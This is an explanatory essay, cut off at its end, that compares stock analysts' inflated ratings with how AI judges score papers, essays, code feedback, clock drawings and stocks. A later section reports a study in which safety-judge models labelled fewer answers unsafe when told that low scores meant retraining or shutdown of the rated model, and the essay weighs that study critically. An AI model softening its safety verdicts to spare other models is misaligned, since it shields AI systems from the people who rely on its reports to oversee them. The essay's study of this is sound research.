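Access has probably become less valuable since October 2000, when a US rule, Regulation FD, barred companies from giving important news privately to selected analysts. *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) found that analysts who issued more favourable recommendations gained more in relative accuracy before the rule, but not after it. Managers can still show favour in other ways. *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (Mayew, 2008) found that analysts with more favourable recommendations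 were more likely to be allowed to ask a question on earnings calls.

Investors who use the research can also press for inflated ratings on shares they already hold, because they lose money if a "sell" rating drives the price down. Sallie Krawcheck, then the head of the research firm Sanford C. Bernstein, told Institutional Investor that institutional investors had phoned to demand that an analyst be fired for putting a "sell" on a stock they owned.

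### Sister funds

Many brokerages have sister companies that run mutual funds, and a "strong buy" from the brokerage can raise the value of the funds' holdings. *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism* (Mola and Guidolin, 2007) examined recommendations from 1995 to 2003. Analysts whose sister funds held a stock were 16% more likely than unaffiliated analysts to upgrade it to "strong buy", and a 1% increase in the stock's weight in the funds raised the probability of such an upgrade by 8%.

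The funds might have bought the stocks because the analysts liked them. To reduce this problem, Mola and Guidolin compared ratings with the funds' holdings in the previous quarter. They also found little sign that an upgrade led the funds to change their holdings.

Affiliated analysts' upgrades did better than those of other analysts, although shading would normally make recommendations worse. At large research departments, stocks that affiliated analysts upgraded to "strong buy" earned 6.48% a year more than the return expected for shares of their type, compared with 2.99% for upgrades by unaffiliated analysts. Their sell ratings were less useful. Betting against those stocks earned 1.99% a year, compared with 3.87% for the sells of unaffiliated analysts. Mola and Guidolin explain this by timing, as the affiliated analysts seem to have published good news promptly and bad news reluctantly.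 If so, each upgrade may have been honest, and the analysts showed favouritism by delaying bad news.

Mola and Guidolin also found that reputation only partly restrained analysts' bias. Analysts were less biased about stocks that many other institutions held, where a bad recommendation would be more noticeable. But from 1999 to 2001, star analysts, chosen by an *Institutional Investor* poll, were the most optimistic about their sister funds' holdings.

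### Promotion of optimists

Brokerages may also promote optimists. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed the careers of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. Among equally accurate forecasters, those who were more optimistic than their peers were more likely to make such a move. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more for analysts who covered their own firm's underwriting clients, and for all analysts during the late-1990s boom.

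Ambitious analysts who noticed that firms promoted optimists could have deliberately raised their forecasts. But even if nobody did this, if some analysts are naturally more hopeful and firms keep promoting them, the leading firms will fill up with people who sincerely believe their high forecasts. Hong and Kubik's data can't distinguish between the two processes.

Of all the causes of analysts' optimism, this one is closest to training pressure, since training also keeps whatever gets rewarded.

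### Dropping a company instead of rating it "sell"

An analyst who thinks poorly of a company can stop covering it. A "sell" rating would annoy the company's managers and shareholders, while dropping coverage attracts little notice and frees time for companies whose shares are easier to promote.

McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*, looked for self-selection in the recommendations analysts made when they started and stopped covering companies. Analysts rated newly covered companies higher than those they already followed, and rated companies they were about to drop lower than those they kept. The newly covered companies were later more profitable than the dropped ones, so the analysts' opinions seem to have been sincere and partly justified.

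An analyst's choice of which companies to cover could make the published ratings much more optimistic, even if every rating were honest. Suppose an analyst considers 100 companies and honestly rates 40 of them "buy", 40 "hold" and 20 "sell". The analyst then drops 15 of the sells and 10 of the holds, and starts covering 10 new companies that deserve a "buy". The published ratings are now 50 buys, 30 holds and 5 sells, or 59%, 35% and 6%, which is almost exactly the distribution for the S&P 500 in September 2026.

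Analysts of the largest companies probably don't drop so many. Someone who covers the car industry can't easily ignore General Motors, and clients would notice the gap. Selection is probably stronger among small companies, which many analysts can ignore without explanation. Selection may also partly explain why 75% of the independent brokers' first ratings were buys, since the start of coverage is when analysts have the most freedom to choose companies.

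Selective coverage can itself result from a conflict of interest. Analysts would have less reason to drop companies that deserve "sell" ratings if issuing those ratings did them no harm. The pressure changes which ratings they publish, but not the ratings they give to the companies they keep covering.

### How a conflict of interest compresses a scale

Conflicts of interest explain why ratings might be too high, and they can also explain why ratings are so coarse. Crawford and Sobel (1982) gave the standard argument in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a game theory paper about an informed adviser whose interests differ from those of the person advised.

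Suppose that a company's quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the analyst knows this number. The analyst publishes a rating, which an investor uses to estimate the quality as accurately as possible. The analyst wants that estimate to exceed the true quality by an amount *b*, and is worse off the further it is from this target in either direction. Here *b* measures the conflict of interest, not the slope of a judge's scores. The investor knows *b*. Ratings cost nothing to publish, and no one punishes a false one.

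If *b* = 0.05 and the investor believed exact numbers, an analyst who knew a company's quality to be 0.50 would publish 0.55, so exact numbers can't be both honest and believed. An investor who expected this would subtract 0.05, but the analyst would then publish 0.60, and the investor would have to subtract more.

Broad categories can be credible, because exaggerating by a whole category may raise the investor's estimate further than the analyst wants. But the categories can't be equal in size. If "sell", "hold" and "buy" each covered a third of the scale from 0 to 1, the investor would estimate the quality of a "sell" at 0.167 and of a "hold" at 0.5. An analyst who knows a company's quality is 0.32, which should be a "sell", would like the investor to believe it is 0.37. That is closer to 0.5 than to 0.167, so the analyst would call the company a "hold".

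For a border between two categories to be stable, an analyst whose company lies exactly on it must be indifferent between them. The investor's estimate for each category is its midpoint. If the lower category has width *L* and the upper one width *U*, the two midpoints lie *L*/2 below the border and *U*/2 above it. The analyst's target lies *b* above the border. It is equally far from both midpoints when

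*L*/2 + *b* = *U*/2 − *b*, and so *U* = *L* + 4*b*

Each category must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 in this example. If the lowest of three categories has width *w*, the widths add up to *w* + (*w* + 0.2) + (*w* + 0.4) = 1, so *w* = 0.133. The borders are at 0.133 and 0.467, and the analyst rates 13% of companies "sell", 33% "hold" and 53% "buy". A fourth category is impossible, because the extra widths alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the whole scale has length 1.

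We can check the border at 0.467. The investor's estimate is 0.300 for a "hold", halfway between 0.133 and 0.467, and 0.733 for a "buy", halfway between 0.467 and 1. An analyst with a company at 0.467 wants the investor to believe 0.517. That is 0.217 from each estimate, so the analyst has no reason to prefer either rating.

A stronger conflict leaves fewer usable ratings and puts more companies in the top one:

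| Conflict of interest (*b*) | Most ratings possible | Share of companies in the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100% |

These are the most informative arrangements. Others with fewer categories are also stable, including one in which the investor ignores the analyst, who then has no reason to say anything useful.

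Investors who know *b* are right on average. They understand that "buy" covers more than half of all companies, so they estimate a "buy" company's quality at 0.733, the true average for that group. Across all three ratings, their estimates average 0.5, the same as the true qualities. But they lose detail, because companies at 0.50 and 0.95 get the same label. The standard deviation of their errors is 0.126, compared with 0.096 if the analyst honestly divided the scale into equal thirds and 0.289 if there were no ratings. A line fitted to their estimates against the true qualities would have a slope of 0.81, so their estimates show scale compression but no leniency.

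The analyst doesn't gain from inflating ratings either, because the investor's average estimate is no higher than it would have been with honest ratings. The estimate is also less precise. But an analyst can't fix this by deciding to be honest, because investors can't see the decision and would go on discounting the ratings.

With *b* = 0.07, the three-category version gives 5% sells, 33% holds and 61% buys, which is close to the S&P 500 ratings of September 2026. This is weak evidence for the model, since the selection example produced similar shares without any conflict. The model also can't reproduce the peak of 2000, when 74% of ratings were buys, because with three categories it never puts more than two-thirds of companies in the top one, whatever the value of *b*.

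Real investors don't know exactly how strong an analyst's conflict is. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) adapts the argument to this case. In its model, some analysts want to inform investors, others want to raise the share price, and investors can't tell which is which. Any such doubt prevents analysts from conveying everything they know, so they use categories like those at brokerages. Under some conditions, an honest analyst can still convey bad news credibly, because an analyst who wanted a higher price wouldn't have volunteered it. But an honest analyst can never fully convey good news, because an analyst who wanted a higher price might have said the same thing. Investors may still be right on average across all analysts, but they trust the honest ones too little and the others too much.

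Both models assume a rater with a goal and a reader who reasons about that goal. If investors instead took every rating at face value, the analyst with *b* = 0.05 would be lenient, adding 0.05 to each rating up to the top of the scale. The result therefore depends on whether investors discount analysts' ratings, which is an empirical question. Both models also assume that the rater faces no penalty for distorting a rating. This is truer of a "buy" than of an earnings forecast, which can soon be checked against the company's results.

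An AI judge meets these conditions only if it prefers the reader to believe something other than the truth. If it doesn't, its scores must be compressed for another reason, such as uncertainty about the right answer. A reward model's scores also have no reader who reasons about motives. The argument better fits a developer that publishes test results for its own model, because buyers can take the developer's interest into account.

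## Do AI judges rate too high? The measurements

Some AI judges score work far higher than human graders do and others far lower, and the same judge can do both when the work or the rubric changes. AI judges are most clearly lenient when they review research papers and most clearly severe when they mark essays. When language models forecast returns and rate stocks, as analysts do, they tend to be optimistic.

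### Reviews of research papers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, publishes the human reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so researchers can give an AI judge the same papers and compare its scores with the reviewers'. In 2026 the scale ran from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 4 just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 just above it.

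Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, compared AI and human scores for 50 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2026. They gave the models the versions the human reviewers had read, since authors often fix faults afterwards, and included the conference's reviewing guidelines in the prompt. The human scores averaged 4.3, while those from OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 6.8. Two models that anyone can download, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, each averaged 7.9.

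| | 29 rejected papers | 21 accepted papers | Gap | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.65 | 5.18 | 1.53 | |
| GPT-5 | 6.41 | 7.29 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.03 | 8.00 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.86 | 7.95 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 gave rejected papers a higher average score than human reviewers gave accepted ones. Its scores still correlated moderately with the reviewers' scores, so they could be somewhat useful to a conference that knew GPT-5 was lenient. The other two models gave nearly every paper about an 8, so rescaling their scores could not make them informative.

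GPT-5 compresses the scale less than the raw numbers suggest. Individual human scores had a standard deviation of 1.9, compared with 1.0 for GPT-5, 0.8 for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. But much of the human spread comes from reviewers who disagree about the same paper. The figures for accepted and rejected papers imply that papers' average human scores had a standard deviation of only about 1.25, much closer to GPT-5's. The human gap of 1.53 between accepted and rejected papers is probably too large as well, because the conference used these same scores to decide what to accept, so a paper that happened to get generous reviewers was more likely to get in. GPT-5's average leniency of 2.5 points is unaffected.

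GPT-5 listed papers' faults and still recommended them, so its high scores don't seem to come from overlooking problems. Its reviews mentioned 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised between them, while a single human reviewer mentioned 27% of those raised by the others. The difference is largely because GPT-5 wrote more than seven times as many words, and it nearly vanished when Fichtl and colleagues adjusted for length.

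Newer models gave a different result at the same conference. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, used 300 papers on matched topics. A third were rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted as talks ("orals"), which ICLR reserves for a small number of papers. These are the median scores:

| | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
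|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini was lenient throughout and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from the human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, but gave orals lower scores than the reviewers did. None of the three models gave any paper a 0 or a 10, and none distinguished posters from orals.

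The harshness towards orals may be partly regression to the mean, since the conference chose those papers with the help of the human scores.

GPT-5.4's ratings were less lenient than GPT-5's, but the two studies that tested them used different prompts. Fichtl and colleagues had the model write the review one field at a time, with each field depending on the earlier ones, while Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez asked for the whole review at once. Nobody has run both models on both prompts, so the improvement could come from the model or the prompt.

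### Human reviewers who use AI

Many human reviewers now use AI to help write their reviews. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and two similar conferences, and used the frequency of typical AI vocabulary to estimate which texts a model had helped to write. In the 2024 and 2025 ICLR data, reviewers who used AI gave higher scores than other reviewers did, by 0.25 points for papers without detectable AI help and 0.63 points for papers with it. Reviewers who used AI therefore appeared to favour papers written with its help.

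Comparing reviews of the same paper removed most of that difference. Among 10,945 papers that had both kinds of review, scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.24 points higher for the first group and 0.34 points higher for the second. The remaining gap of 0.10 could be due to chance.

The explanation was leniency towards weak papers. The researchers sorted papers by one human review and compared their other reviews, which guards against regression to the mean. AI-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unassisted ones did, but scored middling and good papers almost the same. Papers written with AI made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited from this leniency more often.

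A person who uses AI to write a review can still choose the score, so this doesn't measure the model's own leniency. To measure that, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write complete reviews of ICLR 2025 papers. It scored almost every paper between 6 and 7, whatever its quality. Its scores were higher than those in the human reviews by 1.6 points for papers written without AI and 2.2 points for those written with it, but by only about 0.7 points for accepted papers alone. Human reviewers evidently didn't just copy scores like these. They may have lowered them, or used AI only to polish the wording.

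In a related task, GPT-4o was much stricter than the conference. The researchers gave it all the human reviews for each of 230 papers and asked for a final decision. It accepted 44 papers, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted. The same model can therefore be lenient in one task and strict in another, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models may behave differently.

### Feedback on student code

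Jain and colleagues tested 14 AI judges on feedback for 366 faulty Python programs written by high school students. Human experts labelled feedback from six language models. Most of the judges were at least as lenient as the one in the earlier worked example, which passed 96% of good answers and rejected 25% of bad ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also passed the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

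The judges' leniency towards bad feedback had only a modest effect on the overall pass rates, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad. The largest error was an underestimate. Experts accepted 92.8% of the feedback by one model, Qwen Coder Plus, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% (17.6 points too low) to 97.6% (4.8 points too high). Some of the underestimation may be due to a technical fault, as about a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unusable.

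All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and their task was hard because they had to work out what the student meant, what the program did and whether the suggested repair would help. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked science answers against a list of required points and wrongly gave credit for only about a tenth of the points that were missing. That could be because the model was better, the task was easier, or both.

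### Essays and other work scored by rubric

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay audit, provides the strongest evidence for severity. Its author fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Twelve judges marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Only Llama 3.3 70B gave higher scores on average than the human reference, by 30 points. The other 11 averaged between 23 and 189 points lower, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the harshest. The average across all 12 judges was 88 points below the reference.

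The Brazilian human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who gave them. If those markers were generous, a fair judge would look harsh. This is less of a concern for the audit's 1,400 English essays, which were each scored by two trained graders. The two graders' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale. All 11 AI judges tested on these essays were harsher than the graders on all four sets, by between 1% of the scale (Qwen3 32B on one set) and 42% (Claude Haiku 4.5 on another). Even Llama 3.3, the lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, was 4% to 28% below the graders.

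The judges had to return scores without first writing out their reasoning, and they might have scored differently if they had written it out. When the author reworded the rubric, the judges' ranking from harshest to mildest on the English essays also changed considerably, but their overall disagreement changed less. The gap between the harshest and mildest judges, on the set where it was largest, was 33% of the scale with the original rubric and 26% with the new one.

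Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested newer models on more kinds of work and found that they mostly rated lower than humans did. Three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated seven sets of items that humans had rated by level, including essays by learners of English, conversations and answers from chatbots. On six of the seven sets, all three judges gave lower ratings on average than the humans. Asking for more reasoning or using each company's more expensive model did not change this.

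The difference was largest for the learners' essays. Of the human labels, 36.3% were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from any language-model judge. Part of this difference comes from rounding. Each label is an average of several human ratings, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded halves up, so 3.5 became 4. Nearly half of the averages ended in .5, so rounding raised the human average by about 0.23 of a level.

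The rest could be because the human raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't state, such as overlooking small slips, or because the judges avoid the top levels. Rao and Callison-Burch say that their data can't separate these explanations. They also tested Perplexity's Decider, a language model retrained, largely on existing labelled datasets, to choose among fixed answers. Its results suggest that severity is avoidable. In one of its modes, it matched 51.0% of the labels on the learners' essays, about as often as a human rater matched the other raters (51.4%). The three ordinary judges matched between 14% and 30%.

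GPT-4o and GPT-5 were lenient reviewers and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna was severe, but their tasks were too different for this to be good evidence of a trend towards strictness. In the essay audit, where old and new versions marked the same Brazilian essays, the new versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient. Scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 with 4.6. They rose by 125 between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite and fell by 71 between two generations of Llama.

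### Clock drawings

In a third pattern, AI judges score bad work too high and good work too low. This appears in a test that doctors sometimes use to screen for dementia, in which the patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. On one common scale, a drawing that isn't recognisable as a clock gets a 0 and an accurate one gets a 5. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had four language models score 597 such drawings, about 100 at each point on the scale.

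GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four, coming within one point of the human score 92% of the time. That figure counts one-point errors as agreement, and they were common at the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, it gave 57 a 1. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5.

A grader that misjudges a drawing at either end of the scale can only err towards the middle, so any imperfect grader would compress its scores somewhat. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image-recognition model that they had trained on clock drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of the drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. The slope of GPT-5's scores was just 0.05 lower than the trained model's. GPT-5 does compress its scores, but much less than the figures for 0s and 5s suggest.

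Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 was avoiding extreme scores, since it was able to give them. Uncertainty about the scoring standard would explain the results at least as well. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to 22 that deserved a 5, so it apparently couldn't tell the top two levels apart. When the prompt included 30 scored examples, the share of drawings deserving a 5 that it scored correctly rose from 22% to 52%, which also suggests uncertainty about the standard. The share for 0s rose less, from 35% to 41%.

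Caution about medical diagnosis doesn't seem to be the cause. Removing all clinical language from the prompt made the scores worse, and GPT-5 then recognised only 5% of the 5s.

The other models' scores were too low as well as bunched together. On this scale, a score of 3 or below suggests cognitive impairment. GPT-5.4 gave such a score to 55% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5, Claude 4 Sonnet to 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72%, compared with 19% for GPT-5.

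### Language models that rate stocks

The most direct way to compare language models with stock analysts is to have the models forecast stock returns. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, showed GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for a stock and asked for a forecast of the next month. They repeated this for 10,000 randomly chosen combinations of stock and month between 1926 and 2023. The forecasts averaged 2.2% a month, while the past returns in the prompts averaged 1.4% and the returns that followed averaged 1.15%. Over a year, 2.2% a month compounds to about 30% and 1.15% to about 15%.

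GPT-4o rarely forecast a loss, which accounts for part of the excess. Suppose four stocks have returned −2%, 0%, 2% and 4% a month, an average of 1%. A forecaster who repeats those returns but replaces the loss with zero will predict an average of 1.5%. It's reasonable to expect a positive return from a stock that has recently done badly, since investors wouldn't otherwise hold it, but a forecaster who raises the low predictions for this reason should also lower the high ones.

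Two other models produced similar results in a later version of the study. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk that Green gave in January 2026, forecasts from three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 2% a month, compared with actual returns of 1.12%. The researchers also asked for the return that each stock had only a one in ten chance of exceeding. Those answers were too low, which means the models underestimated how high returns would be in the best months. Telling the models about research on such overly optimistic forecasts made little difference.

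The prompts in the original study didn't name the companies, so GPT-4o's forecasts couldn't have been too high because of the pressure that analysts face from their ties to companies.

Missing information can also make a model optimistic. Charles C.Y. Wang of Harvard Business School had ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, assess about 5,000 listed Chinese companies, according to Boing Boing's *Harvard*. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's, and it recommended buying more often, although the researchers had expected each model to favour its own country's companies. ChatGPT's forecast errors were also 13% larger, so the gap was not simply due to DeepSeek being too pessimistic. The excess optimism disappeared when the researchers gave ChatGPT Chinese news, much of it negative, that its training data had apparently lacked. This resembles a selection effect, but the unfavourable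 items were missing from what the model had read, not from the ratings it published.

A model can also adopt the optimism of the analysts whose reports it reads. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports, of which 72% were bullish, 27% neutral and only 26 reports, or 0.3%, bearish. They asked 19 models, many of them small or old, to read each report and give their own rating. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst 94.6% of the time. When Hu and Zhao deleted the opening sentence, which stated the analyst's rating, GPT-5.1 still agreed 87.4% of the time, presumably because the rest of the report supported the same rating. Even at 87.4% agreement, GPT-5.1 must have rated at least about 60% of the companies bullish.

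Hu and Zhao also replaced the analyst's rating with a false one, and GPT-5.1 then gave the false rating 33.5% of the time. When the report contained no rating, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases, so it would have given the false rating on its own at most that often. Adding the false rating must therefore have changed its answer for at least a fifth of the reports.

Copying analysts did not make the models accurate. Hu and Zhao classed 30% of the stocks as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish, based on their later returns. By this standard, the analysts' ratings were right 33% of the time, and GPT-5.1's were right 33% of the time when it was given the analyst's rating and 34% when it wasn't. Assigning the analysts' ratings to the stocks at random would also have been right about 33% of the time, and calling every stock neutral would have been right 40% of the time.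 The share of stocks in each class depends partly on how the classes are defined, as it does for "buy", so the test is stronger evidence that the ratings were uninformative than that they were too high.

### Do judges pull towards a centre of their own?

One hypothesis could reconcile many of these results. Perhaps each judge has a score it regards as typical and pulls everything towards it. In symbols,

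score = *c* + *b* × (quality − *c*)

where *c* is the judge's centre and *b*, as before, is the slope. If *b* is below 1, work worse than *c* gets too high a score and work better than *c* too low a score. The average error is

average error = (1 − *b*) × (*c* − average quality)

A judge with a centre of 6 and a slope of 0.5 will rate papers one point too high if they deserve a 4 on average, and one point too low if they deserve an 8.

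Such a judge would be rational. If the evidence about an essay is unclear, the guess with the smallest expected squared error lies between the quality the evidence suggests and that of a typical essay. The less clear the evidence, the closer the guess should be to the typical essay, and the lower the slope. The judge's centre is then its estimate of average quality, which may be wrong for the work it is marking.

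The table shows how far the AI scores were above or below the human ones for weaker and better work.

| Judge | Work and scale | Weaker work | Better work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Papers, 0–10 | +2.8 (rejected) | +2.1 (accepted) | Fichtl and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout | Papers, 0–10 | +4.4 (rejected) | +2.8 (accepted) | Fichtl and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Papers, 0–10, medians | +2 (rejected) | +1.5 (orals) | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez |
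| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Papers, 0–10, medians | 0 (rejected) | −0.5 (orals) | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez |
| Human reviewers using AI | Papers, 1–10 | +0.4 to +0.5 (weakest) | about 0 (strongest) | *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* |
| 12 essay judges | Brazilian essays, 0–1,000 | +62 (weakest fifth) | −216 (strongest fifth) | *LLM Judges as Raters* |

In every row, the judges are more lenient with weaker work than with stronger work, as the hypothesis predicts. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and it affects every row except the one for human reviewers using AI. The best evidence therefore comes from that row and from the English essays with two graders. Compression remained in two of the four essay sets after the check for regression to the mean. The other two sets count against the hypothesis.

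Some judges also have no useful centre. GPT-5's scores for accepted and rejected papers lie on a line that meets the human scores at about 10, the top of the scale. Its scores were above the human scores for both groups, so a constant shift describes most of its error. Llama 4 Scout fits the hypothesis better. Its centre is 8 and its slope is about zero, so it gave accepted and rejected papers nearly the same score.

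If judges have centres, these seem to depend on the rubric and the task as well as the judge. In the essay audit, 11 judges marked 125 of the Brazilian essays again, this time with one overall score instead of five separate ones. Their severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and in different directions for different judges. A fixed centre for each judge can't explain these changes, or why GPT-4o was lenient as a reviewer but strict as a decision-maker.

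The measurements only partly support the first premise, that AI judges give high and bunched scores as analysts do. Bunching is common but not universal. Some models typically give high scores when they review papers, check code or forecast returns, but most judges mark essays too low.

To test the hypothesis directly, a researcher could have one judge score two batches of essays with the same rubric, one batch mostly weak and the other mostly strong, and have two people independently grade each essay. The researcher would then estimate *b* and *c* from the weak batch and use them to predict the judge's average error on the strong one. A judge with a constant shift would make the same average error on both batches, while a judge with a centre between the two batches' averages would, on average, score the weak batch too high and the strong batch too low.

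A second experiment could test whether the centre reflects an expectation about typical work or a habit of using certain numbers. The researcher would tell the judge that the essays in a batch average 4 out of 10, or 8 out of 10, and change nothing else. If the centre reflects an expectation, the scores should move towards the stated average, most of all for essays that are hard to judge. If it reflects a habit, the scores should hardly move.

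## Does a judge go easier when it knows whom its score affects?

Analysts tend to rate a company higher when their employer's business, their access to managers or their own pay depends on it. If relational pressure also explains why some AI judges are lenient, four things should hold:

- The judge can tell from the prompt whose work it is rating, or what depends on the score.
- It changes its score because of that information.
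- It changes the score upwards.
- The change is largest for work that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, where a generous mark is easiest to defend.

Two experiments published in 2026 tested this by changing only what the prompt revealed about the consequences, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### When a low score means shutdown

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. Most of the answers were to requests from HarmBench and WildGuard, two test sets about harmful behaviour. They were a mix of proper answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers and borderline ones, such as an accurate account of dangerous household chemicals that left out the safety warnings.

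The basic prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. Three other prompts each added a notice about the models under evaluation. In one, models with low scores would have to be retrained, in another they would be shut down permanently, and in the third, models with high scores would be released to millions of users. Each judge labelled every answer under all four prompts, which made 18,240 verdicts.

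DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the largest fall in unsafe verdicts on the two safety sets. With the basic prompt, it rated 33.1% of HarmBench's borderline answers unsafe. When the notice mentioned release to millions of users, the model rated 23.3% unsafe, a fall of 9.8 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues give an average fall of about 3 points, but that is close to the figure for HarmBench alone. Their full results for the two sets, averaged over the three judges and four kinds of answer, show a smaller effect:

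| Notice added to the prompt | HarmBench | WildGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores mean retraining | −3.2 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Low scores mean shutdown | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| High scores mean wide release | −2.8 | +0.4 | −1.2 |

Averaged over all three notices, the share of unsafe verdicts fell by 1.6 points. Gupta and colleagues also report that 58 of the 72 combinations of judge, notice, test set and kind of answer showed leniency, but they counted combinations that didn't change. In their tables, the share fell in 46 combinations, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. In six of the 10, it couldn't have fallen because the judge had called no refusals unsafe to begin with.

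Even so, chance would be very unlikely to produce 46 falls against 16 rises if the combinations were independent. They aren't, because Gupta and colleagues compared all three notices with the same verdicts from the basic prompt. If a judge happened to be strict in the basic-prompt run, all three notices would appear to make it more lenient. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, whose settings let its verdicts vary from run to run.

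A bigger problem is that none of the prompts added a notice that mentioned no consequences. The three notices also carried the heading "important context" and described the evaluation as, for example, a critical safety audit. A notice of the same length about the date of the audit might have changed the verdicts just as much.

The differences between the notices don't suggest that the judges were protecting the rated models. Gupta and colleagues expected the shutdown notice to produce the most leniency, since shutdown is the worst outcome for a model. The retraining notice had a larger effect, although the prompt presented retraining as a way to improve the model. They also expected judges to become stricter when high scores meant release, and call the opposite result a paradox. But favouring the rated model could explain that result, since high scores would help the model get released as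 well as avoid shutdown. Judges would also have become more lenient in all three cases if they reacted that way to any official-sounding notice.

On HarmBench, the leniency does seem to be concentrated in unclear cases. Unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 5.9 points for borderline answers and 1.6 points for the other three kinds. Part of this difference arises because a share that starts near 0% or 100% has few verdicts close to changing. When the notice mentioned shutdown, for example, the judge Qwen2.5 gave fewer unsafe verdicts for each of these kinds of answer:

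| Kind of answer (150 of each) | Unsafe, basic prompt | Unsafe, shutdown notice | Fall in the odds of an unsafe verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | 15 | 11 | 29% |
| Borderline | 58 | 50 | 21% |
| Overtly harmful | 144 | 138 | 52% |

The share of unsafe verdicts changed most for borderline answers when measured in percentage points, but least when measured in odds. Odds are the ratio of unsafe to safe verdicts, and they allow for the fact that a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. The numbers are too small to show that Qwen was more lenient towards clear cases, but they don't support the claim that it was more lenient towards borderline ones either.

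A third test set, MT-Bench, contained ordinary questions that a model has no reason to refuse. The judges called many refusals of these questions unsafe, and they did so more often with every one of the three notices. Most combinations with flawed answers to the same questions moved towards leniency, by as much as 12.5 points for the judge DeepSeek-V3. A general wish to spare the rated model can't explain both results. (DeepSeek-R1's figures for this set cover only about ten answers of each kind, so they add little.)

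Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any sign that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 cases. They conclude that the bias is hidden. But the notices may have changed the verdicts for some reason unrelated to the consequences. The search may also have failed, since its keywords included "consequence" and "production", which we would expect to appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.

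### When a high score means more pay

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, used an earlier experiment in which people hired online typed out text from hard-to-read images. Each worker completed ten pages of ten images. A human supervisor saw how many images the worker got right on one randomly chosen page, and the average and spread of all workers' results. The supervisor then gave a rating from 0 to 100, which was meant to be the percentage of all 100 images the worker got right.

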